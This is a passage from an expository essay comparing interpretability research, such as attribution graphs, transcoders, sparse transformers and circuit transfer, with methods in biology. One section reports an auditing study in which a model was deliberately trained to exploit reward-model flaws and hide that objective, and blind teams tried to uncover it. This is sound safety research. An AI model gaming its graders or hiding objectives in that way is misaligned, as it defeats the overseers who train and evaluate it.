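1. *Replace the MLP neurons.* The researchers train a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the MLP output at that layer and every later one. The version for Haiku has 30 million features.
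2. *Freeze the attention patterns.* As in pattern-preserving ablation, they hold every head to the attention pattern it had when the original model processed the chosen prompt. They also fix the divisors used in layer normalisation.
3. *Add error nodes.* The transcoder's predictions are never quite right. An error node supplies the missing part of an MLP output. It has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nothing in the graph explains it.
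4. *Compute the edges.* Each edge is a number, given by the formula below.
5. *Prune.* They keep the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output.
6. *Group by hand.* They combine features that play similar roles on this prompt into "supernodes" and label them.

The edge from a source feature *s* to a target feature *t* is

A(s→t) = a_s · Σ_ℓ (W_dec,s,ℓ)ᵀ J_ℓ W_enc,t

Here a_s is the activity of *s* on this prompt, W_dec,s,ℓ is the vector that *s* writes at layer ℓ, and W_enc,t is the vector with which *t* reads the residual stream. J_ℓ describes how the residual stream and the frozen attention heads carry a change from layer ℓ to the point where *t* reads. The sum runs over the layers from the one where *s* reads to the one just before *t*.

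With attention and normalisation frozen, a feature's total input is exactly the sum of its incoming edges. Suppose a "say Austin" feature receives 1.2 from a Texas feature (an activity of 2 times a connection of 0.6), 0.9 from a "say a capital" feature and −0.2 from an error node. Its input is 1.9, and it becomes active if that exceeds its threshold. On a prompt where the Texas feature is inactive, the edge from it is zero.

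For pruning, the researchers take the edges' absolute values and scale them so that those entering each node add up to 1. If M is the resulting table, then

B = M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

gives the influence of each node on every other along paths of one step, two steps and so on. They typically keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output. This leaves about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges, but a pruned graph can still contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping as well, but no method covered all the groupings they needed.

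Before pruning, the rebuilt model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. This is no evidence that the features are right, since the error nodes would make up the difference for a bad transcoder too. A harder test is to run the transcoder without error nodes or frozen attention. In an 18-layer test model, the best transcoder then matched the original's top prediction on 50% of prompts. (The researchers had left out prompts that the original got wrong or found very easy.)

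### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might do this by first inferring that the state is Texas, or by using a learned direct association between the two cities. In Lindsey and colleagues' graph, Dallas features activate Texas features, and "capital" features activate "say a capital" features. The Texas and "say a capital" features then both lead to "say Austin" features and the answer. The graph also has direct edges from Dallas to Austin, so it contains both the two-step route and a shortcut.

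The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, the researchers changed activations in Haiku itself. When they inhibited the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they inhibited the "capital" features, the "say a capital" features weakened and the Texas features hardly changed. Inhibiting the "say a capital" features made Haiku continue with words that were not capitals.

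They also made a graph for the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found California features where the Texas ones had been. When they inhibited the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked with places that are not US states, though some needed a stronger intervention.

Lindsey and colleagues clamp activations over a range of layers, so within that range a direct effect from one feature to the next is bound to match the graph. They therefore give most weight to effects on the model's output, which the method does not guarantee. The swap is better evidence for the two-step account than weakening the Texas features, because damage to the model could have produced many wrong answers, but the two-step account predicts "Sacramento" specifically. The swap doesn't show how much the model normally relies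 on the Texas step, because the shortcut could contribute as well.

The Dallas graph is also one of the successes. Lindsey and colleagues write that their graphs give "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts" they tried, and that even then the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Some of the failures occur because the method freezes attention. When a passage mentions Aunt Sally and later says "Aunt", an induction head can supply the name, but the graph shows only that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", not why the model attended to the earlier one. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the question without explaining how the model identified 1945 as correct. In another failure, on a scrambled request for malicious software, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words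 were error nodes.

### Whether the graph matches the model

Ameisen and colleagues also tested the method more systematically on 20 prompts. They ablated every feature in each graph and compared the effects on later features with the influence shown in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement. In a separate test, they made the same change in the original model and in the replacement model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over later layers, so short paths in an attribution graph are more reliable than long ones.

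A transcoder can also reproduce a layer's outputs by a different mechanism from the layer's own. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows this with a network that takes the absolute value of each of its inputs separately. The transcoder's training data repeatedly included one combination of inputs, with the first three set to 1 and the rest to 0. The sparsity penalty led the transcoder to learn a single feature for that combination, just as it leads SAEs to learn compound features. The transcoder's outputs were accurate, but a graph would have shown the three inputs acting together, although each affects only its own output in the network. Olah largely fixed the problem by also training the transcoder to match how the network's outputs respond to small changes in its inputs. He presents this as a preliminary result on a toy problem.

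*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes an error that matters more for the Dallas example. The researchers built a network that outputs "yes" if exactly one of *a* and *b* is true and exactly one of *c* and *d* is true. Its first layer evaluates each pair separately, and its second layer combines the results. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features wrote both the intermediate results and the final answer, so a graph would show the inputs leading straight to the answer.

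The sparsity penalty is again the reason. Suppose the penalty on an active feature is proportional to the length of all its output vectors joined together. Two features with output vectors of length 1 would each incur a penalty of 1, or 2 in total. One feature that writes both vectors would incur a penalty of √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41, so skipping the intermediate feature lowers the total penalty.

A forum post about the same work gives indirect evidence from real models. In Gemma 2, nearly all the influence in cross-layer graphs came from features in the first two layers, whereas in graphs built with a separate transcoder for each layer, the influence came about equally from every layer. In the comments, one reader objected that a mismatch matters only if the circuit makes wrong predictions about new inputs. One of the researchers replied that two methods of multiplication can give the same answer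 for every input, and that the purpose of tracing a model's circuits is to find out which method it uses.

This bias makes the Texas step in the Dallas graph somewhat more credible, since the step appeared even though the training objective favours leaving such steps out. The direct edge from Dallas to Austin is more doubtful. It may be a real shortcut in Haiku or an artifact of training the transcoder to use few features.

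*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extends the method with explanations of attention patterns, which the original graphs lack. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, also at ICML in 2026) reports that MLP neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as SAE features do, and traces circuits through the neurons. Using neurons would avoid the mismatch between a transcoder and the layer it replaces. However, Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons substantially worse than transcoder features on their own measures, so whether to use neurons or features as nodes remains in dispute.

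Anthropic released its circuit-tracing tools for open models in May 2025 (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025), and Neuronpedia has published replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025), Harrasse, Draye and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of languages and found that very similar features were active across languages. *DifFRACT* (2026) uses 32 transcoders to extend the approach to an image-generating model.

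### Comparing the arrows

| | Pathway arrow | Attribution edge |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Binding, chemical modification or a mutant's effect | A number computed from activity and weights |
| Scope | Many cells, often from several species | One prompt |
| Strength | Usually not shown | Exact for the replacement, approximate for the model |
| Inhibition of an inactive part | Shown | Not shown by default |
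| Feedback loops | Common | Impossible within one run |

The most important difference is scope. A biologist who draws LET-60 → LIN-45 means that the first protein can activate the second whenever both are present and nothing else interferes. An attribution edge records how much one feature contributed to another on one input, so it is more like a measurement of how much signal passed from LET-60 to LIN-45 in one cell during one minute.

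To pool their graphs, as biologists pool results from different cells, interpretability researchers first need to find the same nodes in each graph. *let-60* is the same gene in every cell of a worm, but a learned dictionary may divide one concept among many features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Their hand-made groups of features avoid this problem on a single prompt but make it harder to compare prompts.

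In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) had already set out to describe circuits in a way that does not depend on the input. The part of the connection between two features that passes straight through the residual stream is the same on every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues calculated these fixed connections and found that many of the strongest linked features with no clear relation. They attribute this to interference: millions of features share one residual stream, so some pairs have strong connections by accident, but these connections never affect the output because the two features are never active together. Biologists who mix proteins in a test tube have a similar problem, since two proteins that bind strongly there may never meet in a living cell.

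One remedy is to weight each fixed connection V by how often and how strongly the two features are active together:

weighted connection = V · E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t]

where E is an average over many texts. This made more of the strongest connections interpretable, but it also made some tiny connections look important and handled inhibition badly. If one feature reliably switches another off, the two are rarely active together, so the formula discounts exactly the connection that matters. Restricting the analysis to one subject worked better. Among features active on 10,000 addition problems, features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 fed features for answers ending in 5. These arrows do resemble those in a pathway diagram, because they hold across a whole class of inputs.

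Lindsey and colleagues' comparison with a wiring diagram of the brain suits the fixed connections better than the attribution graphs. An animal's nerve cells stay connected while it sleeps, but an attribution edge disappears when its source is inactive. Ameisen and colleagues call the fixed connections a "connectome", the neuroscientists' word for a complete wiring diagram.

Pathway diagrams and attribution graphs also differ in how they show inhibition. In a pathway diagram, a blunt-ended line shows that one protein blocks another, and the blocked protein appears even if it is inactive. An attribution graph includes only active features by default. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, which features for familiar names suppress. When the model confidently answers a question about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features are inactive, so the graph omits them. The researchers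 found this mechanism by comparing prompts about familiar and unfamiliar names, much as a geneticist compares a mutant fly with a normal one.

Feedback has no direct counterpart in a transformer. The mammalian version of MPK-1 adds phosphate groups to proteins earlier in its own pathway, which weakens the signal that activated it. Within a single run, a transformer layer can affect only later layers. Some of those later layers may do a job similar to feedback, so some researchers look for feedback loops stretched out over several layers.

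### Network motifs

The biologist Uri Alon and his colleagues developed the idea of a *network motif*, a small pattern of arrows that occurs much more often in a real network than in randomised versions of it. In one motif, the *feedforward loop*, gene X regulates gene Y, and both regulate gene Z. Alon's group counted about 40 of these loops in the transcription network of *E. coli*, and about 7 in randomised networks where each gene kept the same number of arrows. The loop is *coherent* if the direct and indirect routes from X to Z both activate Z or both repress it.

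Lindsey and colleagues point out that the Dallas, Texas and Austin nodes form a coherent feedforward loop, since Dallas promotes Austin both directly and through Texas. The loop's function in cells does not carry over. When X activates Y in a cell and Z needs both, Z cannot switch on until enough Y has built up, so the loop ignores brief bursts of X. In the Dallas graph, the effects of the two routes add up within a single forward pass. The loop may also be common in transformers merely because the residual stream makes each layer's output available to every later layer. A fair comparison with randomised graphs would have to preserve this connectivity.

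*Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* makes a bolder claim, that some of the motifs in transcription networks also occur in vision networks if one unrolls them in time. To unroll a loop, draw a new copy of its genes for each moment and point the arrows from each copy to the next. The example is a *toggle switch*, in which two genes inhibit each other and each activates itself, so that one ends up on and the other off. Olah compares this with a vision network's detectors for dog heads facing left and right. Suppose that each layer computes

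next left = 2 × left − 1.5 × right

next right = 2 × right − 1.5 × left

and sets negative values to zero. If the detectors start at 1 for left and 0.8 for right, the next layer has 0.8 and 0.1, and the one after that has 1.45 and 0. A slight preference has become a clear decision.

The comparison is reasonable for the decision but not for memory. A cell's toggle switch uses the same two genes throughout and can stay in one state long after the signal has gone. The network uses different neurons in each layer and stops at the last one.

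A cross-layer transcoder could also hide mutual reinforcement between features. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues saw Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other from layer to layer when they used a separate transcoder for each layer. The cross-layer version merged the repeated features, and the reinforcement disappeared from the graph.

The note adds that many standard methods for studying motifs assume very sparse graphs, which neural network weights do not form. If 100 nodes are in a fixed order and each connects to every later one, every set of three forms a feedforward loop, making 161,700 loops. Randomising the arrows would change nothing, because every permitted arrow is present, so the count is not evidence of what the network has learned. Researchers could ignore weak connections, but the result would then depend on the cutoff they chose.

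### Transformers with sparse weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers at OpenAI on Python code that meet the sparsity condition by design. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving about one weight in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. They then chose 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, and searched for the smallest set of nodes that could still perform each task when all other nodes were mean-ablated. These circuits were about a sixteenth the size of those in dense models with similar overall performance.

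The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string. Each edge is a weight, so it is the same on every input. A forum post about the work describes the circuits as "global rather than datapoint dependent". These edges are therefore closer in scope to pathway arrows than attribution edges are.

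Another circuit measures how deeply nested a list is by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. If this explanation is right, a very long nested list should dilute the average and cause a mistake. Such lists did cause mistakes, both in the complete sparse model and in dense models of similar ability. Like Wang and colleagues' test with repeated names, this test checks the explanation against a model's ordinary behaviour.

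But searching for small circuits can give misleading results. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) reproduced the main result on two of three language tasks, with a weaker result on the third, then ran the search on a nonsensical task. After phrases such as "when leo went to the woods", the correct next word was "is" for male names and "when" for female ones. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that chose correctly over 95% of the time, although the model had no reason to have learned this task. The sensible version, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

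In another test, the correct pronoun was the one that matched the first of two names. The search used only sentences where the names had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Many circuits did this and failed when both names had the same gender, whereas the original model chose correctly 81% of the time. Drori used zero ablation, which gave smaller circuits than Gao and colleagues' mean ablation but may have made them less faithful. Drori thinks the fault lies in the search for circuits and that the results are weak evidence about sparse training itself.

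Counting motifs doesn't require this search, because researchers could count patterns among all of a sparse model's weights. The remaining weights also appear to be meaningful. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of them can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. A forum post from the OpenAI project, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, argues that making weights sparse is a straightforward way to rule out interference between unrelated features.

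Sparse training therefore removes the obstacle that Olah described, though only in small models. Even there, the circuits have more connections per node than *E. coli*'s transcription network, which has little more than one arrow per gene. The four main parts of the quotation-mark circuit have about 10 connections each, and six channels in the bracket circuit have about 47 each. The more connections each node has, the more feedforward loops arise by chance. Gao and colleagues also use "motif" more loosely, for a circuit pattern that many transformers might share, and they measure circuits by size instead of comparing them with randomised networks.

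Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them to match the best commercial systems. They suggest building a series of sparse models up to about the level of GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, and using the motifs found there to guide the search for similar ones in larger models. They also trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change across the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker on a second task, which tested when a line of code should end in a colon.

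## Model organisms and small models: what carries over to the larger case

Gao and colleagues hope that motifs from small sparse transformers will help them find similar ones in larger models. Biologists have made this kind of inference for over a century, using flies, worms and mice to learn about other species. It is justified partly because these animals share ancestors with one another and with us. Most neural networks have no common ancestor, so interpretability researchers need another reason to think that studying a small network can help them understand a large one.

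### Why biologists concentrate on a few species

Biologists use model organisms partly for convenience. Ankeny and Leonelli (2011), in *What's so special about model organisms?*, note that they are easy to breed and to keep in large numbers. Yeast cells can divide every hour and a half, and a worm grows from egg to adult in about three days. The US National Institutes of Health listed 13 model organisms, including the mouse, the zebrafish, the fruit fly and thale cress, a small weed.

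The most convenient species isn't always the most relevant. Guinea pigs have long pregnancies and few young, so researchers came to prefer mice and rats. But guinea pigs, unlike pigeons, develop a disease like scurvy on certain diets, which made them useful in the discovery of vitamin C.

Ankeny and Leonelli distinguish a model's *target*, the phenomenon researchers use it to study, from its *scope*, the range of species to which they apply the results. For a physiologist who studies frogs to learn how mammals breathe, the target is breathing and the scope is mammals. Researchers begin with what Ankeny and Leonelli call "a sort of promissory note" that the results apply across the scope, because the evidence for this often has to come from outside the project.

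Shared descent is a reason to expect results from a model organism to carry over to other species. Arnon Levy and Adrian Currie view model organisms as specimens of a larger class, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026). Biologists can extend a result from the specimen to the class because they know how closely the species are related and which mechanisms those species share. Almost 99% of mouse genes have a human equivalent, according to *Defining the optimal animal model for translational research* (Weidner, Steinfath and colleagues, 2016).

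Biologists can also test whether equivalent genes do equivalent jobs. When Gehring's group put the mouse version of *eyeless* into flies, it too produced extra eyes, and they were fly eyes. The gene had kept its role in switching on eye development since the last common ancestor of flies and mice, although the two animals' eyes are very different.

This example also shows the limits of inferring from shared descent, since nobody could work out the structure of a mouse's eye from a fly's. Even when two species share a gene, the DNA that controls it has often changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that shared ancestry is harder to rely on when two species have lived in different environments. Laboratory animals live in a very unusual environment. The BJPS Review of Books' *Rachel A Ankeny and Sabina Leonelli, Model Organisms*, a review of the pair's later book, objects that standardised animals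 are a poor guide to humans, who vary widely and respond to their surroundings.

### From rats to people

A toxicologist can't tell from shared ancestry alone whether a substance that causes cancer in rats will also cause it in people. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* reviews a book by the philosopher Daniel Steel that opens with cases like this. To know that rats are a good model for the substance's effects on people, the toxicologist seems to need to know those effects already, which would make the rat study unnecessary. Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle.

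*Models and mechanisms* adds a second difficulty, that an animal can be a useful model even if it differs from humans in ways that affect the result. To solve this, it proposes *comparative process tracing*. In outline, researchers first work out the steps by which the cause produces its effect in the animal. They then decide which steps are most likely to differ in humans, and compare the two species only at those steps.

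Suppose a rat's liver converts a substance into a reactive product that damages DNA and eventually causes tumours. Toxicologists can't give the substance to people, but they can check whether human liver cells in a dish make the same product, and whether people exposed to the substance at work have the same DNA damage. If both are true, the rat result becomes much more credible as evidence about humans, even though nobody has measured the substance's effect on human cancer. The method depends on knowing the steps in the rat and guessing correctly where humans might differ.

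### Two conclusions from the same mice

Doctors had run nearly 150 clinical trials of drugs meant to block inflammation in critically ill patients, and all of them had failed. In *Genomic responses in mouse models poorly mimic human inflammatory diseases*, Seok, Warren and colleagues (2013) asked how well mice reproduce the human response. They compared gene expression in the white blood cells of 167 patients with severe injuries, 244 with burns and four healthy volunteers who had received a small dose of a bacterial toxin. For each condition, they also studied 16 treated mice and 16 controls.

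They chose 4,918 genes that had a mouse counterpart and whose expression had at least doubled or halved in people. In people, the changes after injuries accounted for 91% of the variation in the changes after burns (R² of 0.91), and 97% of the genes changed in the same direction. Between people and mice, R² was at most 0.09, and only about 47–63% of genes changed in the same direction, where chance alone would give 50%.

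Takao and Miyakawa (2015), in *Genomic responses in mouse models greatly mimic human inflammatory diseases*, reanalysed the same data but used only genes that had changed significantly in *both* species. The rank correlations were now between 0.43 and 0.68, and 77–93% of the genes changed in the same direction.

Both sets of numbers can be right. Suppose 100 genes respond to burns in people. In mice, 20 of these respond, 17 of them in the same direction as in people. The other 80 fluctuate at random, so about 40 match the human direction by chance. Agreement is then about 57% across all 100 genes, which is within Seok and colleagues' range, and 85% among the 20 that respond in both species, which is within Takao and Miyakawa's range.

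Choosing genes by the size of their response can't by itself make the directions agree between mice and people, so Takao and Miyakawa's result is good evidence that the two species share part of the response. It can't show how large that part is, because their analysis leaves out every gene that responds only in people. A company choosing a drug target would want to know whether mice and people share a response and how much of it they share.

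Weidner and colleagues used all the genes in the data to measure the activity of whole pathways, so they didn't have to choose genes. The overlap was greater than expected by chance in 96% of comparisons between human datasets and in 57% of comparisons between human and mouse datasets. How well mice matched humans depended heavily on how researchers had made the mice ill. Mice with an injection of *Staphylococcus* bacteria or a punctured gut matched most human studies well. Mice that received a bacterial toxin through a stomach tube, or *Streptococcus* bacteria through the windpipe, did not match them at all. Weidner and colleagues picked out the good models after seeing the results, so these models still needed a test on new data.

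The argument has continued. *Transcriptional Response in a Sepsis Mouse Model* (2022) concludes that mouse cells exposed to a bacterial toxin do respond like patients' cells, so even the toxin may be a good model when researchers use it differently. *Adding robustness to rigor and reproducibility for the three Rs* (2023) presents the original dispute as a case where the choice of statistics reversed the conclusion. It also questions comparing varied human patients with mice of a single inbred strain.

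### Three things that AI researchers call model organisms

| What it is | How researchers get it | Nearest counterpart outside AI |
|---|---|---|
| A small trained language model, such as GPT-2 small | Ordinary training on text | A fly or a strain of yeast |
| A toy or compiled network | Training on an artificial task, or converting a program into weights | A theoretical model |
| A model with a chosen fault | Further training of an existing model | A mouse engineered to have a disease |

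GPT-2 small is a specimen in Levy and Currie's sense. It came out of the same general process as larger language models, so researchers can hope it resembles them in ways nobody planned. A compiled network contains only what someone put there, so it is more like the equations an ecologist writes to study predators and prey, which can clarify an idea but can't reveal an unknown species.

The Stanford Encyclopedia also distinguishes *exemplars*, which represent a group, from *surrogates*, which represent one particular target. Interpretability researchers use GPT-2 small as an exemplar of transformers. A model deliberately given a fault is a surrogate for some future model that might develop the fault on its own. The surrogate only has to resemble that future model in the respects that matter for the fault.

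### Faults that researchers put in deliberately

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic made such a surrogate in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They further trained a language model on invented documents describing flaws in reward models, the automated graders that companies use in training. One supposed flaw was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws, and it also exploited others that the documents described but the later training had not rewarded. Four teams who had not been told about this tried to find out what was wrong with the model. Three succeeded, using methods that included searching its SAE features and training data. The fourth had no access to the model's weights or training data.

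A mouse engineered to carry a disease mutation is useful for similar reasons. The researcher knows what is wrong with it and can compare it with siblings that lack the mutation, just as Marks and colleagues could compare their model with the version that had not learned to exploit the flaws. They could score the four teams only because they knew what was wrong with the model.

A fault put in deliberately may differ internally from one that arises unprompted, even if the behaviour looks the same. Invented documents describe the flaws explicitly and repeatedly, which may lead a model to form representations of them that an SAE can easily find. A model that ordinary training rewarded for thousands of unrelated shortcuts might start to exploit its graders without forming any single feature for doing so. The three teams' success therefore shows that current methods can find a hidden objective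 planted in this way, but is weaker evidence that they would find one that nobody had planned.

Medical researchers accept a similar risk. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they may use an animal because it has the right symptoms, even if they can't reproduce the cause. In research on schizophrenia or autism, for example, they study traits they can measure across species, such as poor working memory, without being sure how these relate to the disorder. Weidner and colleagues' mice give some idea of the danger. Researchers meant all of them to model severe inflammation, but how well they matched patients depended on how they had become ill.

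An AI researcher could run a comparable test by inducing one fault in several ways and seeing whether the same method detects it each time. That would still compare artificial faults only with one another. Seok and colleagues recommend describing the human disease at the molecular level first, then judging an animal by how well it reproduces that description. For a network, this would mean finding a model that developed the fault in ordinary training, recording which features changed, and checking whether deliberately inducing the fault changes the same ones. A few well-documented cases might be enough, so the extrapolator's circle need not prevent extrapolation here.

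### Descent and convergence

Octopuses and vertebrates evolved their camera-like eyes separately. Both have a lens and a retina, since an eye needs something like them to focus an image. In vertebrates, the nerve fibres run in front of the retina and leave through a gap in it, which causes a blind spot that octopuses don't have. Someone who had studied only human eyes could safely predict a blind spot in a chimpanzee but would be wrong to predict one in an octopus. Species that evolve a trait separately tend to share what the task requires, while species that inherit it from a common ancestor can also share details that serve no purpose.

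Two networks that start from different random weights are like the octopus and the vertebrate, but they have more in common. They often share an architecture, a training method and much of their training text. We should therefore expect them to learn similar solutions where the task leaves few good alternatives, but not to match in arbitrary details such as which head performs a particular function.

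Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, call the claim that similar features and circuits form in different networks *universality*. They had seen detectors for curves, and for boundaries between coarse and fine patterns, in several kinds of vision network, including some trained on a different set of images, but they described this evidence as anecdotal. Two features can also be closely correlated without being the same, as detectors for fur and for dogs' bodies might be. A stronger test would be to find matching features in several layers of each network, then show that the weights between them also match.

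Olah and colleagues write that if universality held in its strongest form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features. If it were mostly false, they would have to focus on a few important models "and hope they stop changing every year".

*Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning*, written a year later, expresses more confidence that features recur, but urges care in comparing this with convergent evolution. The familiar biological examples are abilities, such as flight, whereas a feature is internal and so more like a chemical that two species both came to use. Two networks developing the same circuit would be more like the same mutation arising twice. The note also reports that every vision network Olah had studied could detect boundaries between coarse and fine patterns, but that some of the largest had split this detector into several more specialised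 ones.

Fine-tuned versions of one base model start from the same weights, so a researcher could copy an attention head from one version into another and reasonably expect it to work. Copying a head between unrelated networks would make no sense without some translation, such as Gao and colleagues' bridges. Further training of one version may weaken the correspondence, but anyone with both sets of weights can measure how far they have moved apart.

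In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues found an effect of this kind of descent. They gave a model a preference for owls and had it generate lists of numbers. When they trained a second copy of the original model on these numbers, it came to prefer owls too, although the lists never mentioned them. The effect generally failed when the two models came from different base models. The numbers apparently carried a signal that depended on the particular weights both copies had inherited, much as the blind spot depends on how vertebrate eyes happened to evolve.

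### From GPT-2 small to larger networks

Early evidence on transfer was fairly encouraging. In 2023, Lieberum and colleagues applied activation patching and related methods to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and found a small set of components that select the letter in a multiple-choice answer. They could only partly explain how these components worked. In 2024, Merullo and colleagues reported that the indirect-object circuit reappears in GPT-2 medium, and Tigges and colleagues tracked several circuits as models of different sizes trained. Hu and colleagues cite the two 2024 papers as evidence that a circuit's algorithm can remain fairly consistent while the components that carry it out change.

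Convergence would lead us to expect this. A small network can suggest which steps to look for in a larger one, but researchers still have to find which heads perform them there. They are usually better placed than the toxicologist, because they can run the decisive experiment on the larger network if they have its weights.

Experiments don't always carry over to larger models. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the correlation between noising and denoising rankings dropped to 0.15 on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 medium. On the task about the years of a war, it fell from 0.51 in GPT-2 small to 0.10 in GPT-2 XL, the largest model in the family. Because the two low figures come from different tasks, they can't be read as a single trend across model sizes.

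The two figures show that the choice between noising and denoising can matter more in a larger model than it did in GPT-2 small, so researchers who chose one method in the small model can't assume that the choice is equally safe in other models. Neither figure shows that the larger models use different circuits.

A low correlation also doesn't show which heads the methods disagree about. GPT-2 medium has 384 heads. Suppose both methods rank the same 26 at the top, in the same order, and rank the other 358 in unrelated orders because those heads have almost no effect. The correlation would be about 0.19, so a correlation of 0.15 is close to what perfect agreement about the heads that matter would produce. The methods disagree about several important heads in GPT-2 small, so it would be optimistic to assume such agreement here, but comparing only the heads with large effects would settle the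 question. That comparison should include heads that matter by either method. Including only those that matter by both would overstate the agreement, much as comparing only the genes that respond in both species overstates how well mice reproduce the human response.

Researchers sometimes can't repeat an experiment on another model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues left the task about years out of their tests on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 because these models don't produce the last two digits of a year as a single token. It also isn't safe to generalize from one network to the rest. In Tzanakakis and colleagues' census of 22 models, zeroing one extreme MLP row had effects ranging from slight improvement to near-total failure.

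A small network may also lack the ability researchers want to study. *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* notes that basic arithmetic seemed to improve abruptly in language models at about 10 billion parameters. Olah speculates that the models' internal strategy changed at that point. If so, a circuit found in a smaller model that occasionally got sums right could accurately describe how that model works and still mislead researchers about the larger ones.

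### Compiled networks as a test of methods

Researchers know what algorithm a compiled network implements, whereas this is uncertain for a trained network. They write a short program, and software called Tracr converts it into the weights of a transformer. They can then check whether a method for finding circuits recovers the program. This is more like calibrating an instrument on a solution of known concentration than like studying an animal.

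The calibration covers only part of what the method will have to measure. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interactions in 99 of 129 compiled programs, and Tracr's design explains why. Tracr stores each variable in its own set of directions, perpendicular to all the others, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Changing one component therefore affects only the operations that use its output. An interaction can arise only if one of these operations also uses something else that differs between the two inputs, for instance when it compares two counts. Even in the other 30 programs, the interaction was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching a component changed the output.

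A method that fails on the 99 programs without interactions has a basic fault, but one that succeeds may still fail on a trained network, where features share directions and later layers respond to combinations of them. The 30 programs with interactions would be a harder test, and researchers could increase the difficulty by writing programs that compare variables more often. Toy networks that learn through training, like Elhage and colleagues', would test whether a method can handle superposition when the right answer is known. Tracr's networks can't test this because they keep features in separate directions.

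## How causal reasoning differs between organisms and a single network

A trained network, unlike a compiled one, comes with no program to check an explanation against. But researchers can run the same network twice on the same input and change a single value between runs, which they can't do with an animal.

### Comparing groups and rerunning one individual

A geneticist can't observe one mouse both with and without a gene, so she compares a group of mutants with a group of siblings:

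average effect = mean trait of mutants − mean trait of siblings

Suppose ten mutants weigh 27 grams on average and ten siblings weigh 30. Losing the gene seems to reduce weight by about 3 grams, but perhaps every mutant is 3 grams lighter than it would have been, or perhaps half are 6 grams lighter and the rest are unaffected. Using inbred strains makes the animals more alike, but not identical.

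For a network, the researcher can compute the effect on one text *x* directly:

effect on x = output with the head intact − output with the head replaced

Nothing else differs between the two runs, so the result has no sampling error. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) points out that researchers can measure and change every variable in a network with perfect precision, which nobody can do with the weather, an economy or a brain.

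A researcher who wants to make a general claim about a network still has to average over many inputs. "This head raises the logit of the right name" is a claim about many texts, and the test prompts are only a sample of them. The measurements also all come from one network. Testing GPT-2 small on a thousand prompts can't show whether a network trained from different starting weights would have a similar head. Geneticists know less about each mouse than the researcher knows about GPT-2 small, but they study many mice and so can generalize to the strain.

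Even exact comparisons can mislead. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) criticises interpretability researchers for assuming the counterfactual theory of causation, which the philosopher David Lewis set out in 1973. Roughly, the theory counts one event as a cause of another if the second would not have happened without the first. Tests based on it therefore miss both causes in an OR arrangement, where either is enough to produce the effect, because removing one leaves the other in place.

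The other difficulty is that dependence does not always extend along a chain. Suppose a head raises a neuron's value from 3 to 5, and the network answers correctly whenever that value is above 2. The neuron depends on the head, and the answer depends on the neuron, since setting the neuron to 0 would change the answer. But the answer does not depend on the head, because without the head the neuron's value would still be 3. A researcher who has tested the two links separately therefore can't assume that the first part affects the last.

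### What an interchange intervention can establish

Geiger and colleagues describe a network and a proposed explanation of it in the same terms. Each is a *causal model*, a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. An *interchange intervention* has three steps:

1. Run the model on a *source* input and record the value of one variable.
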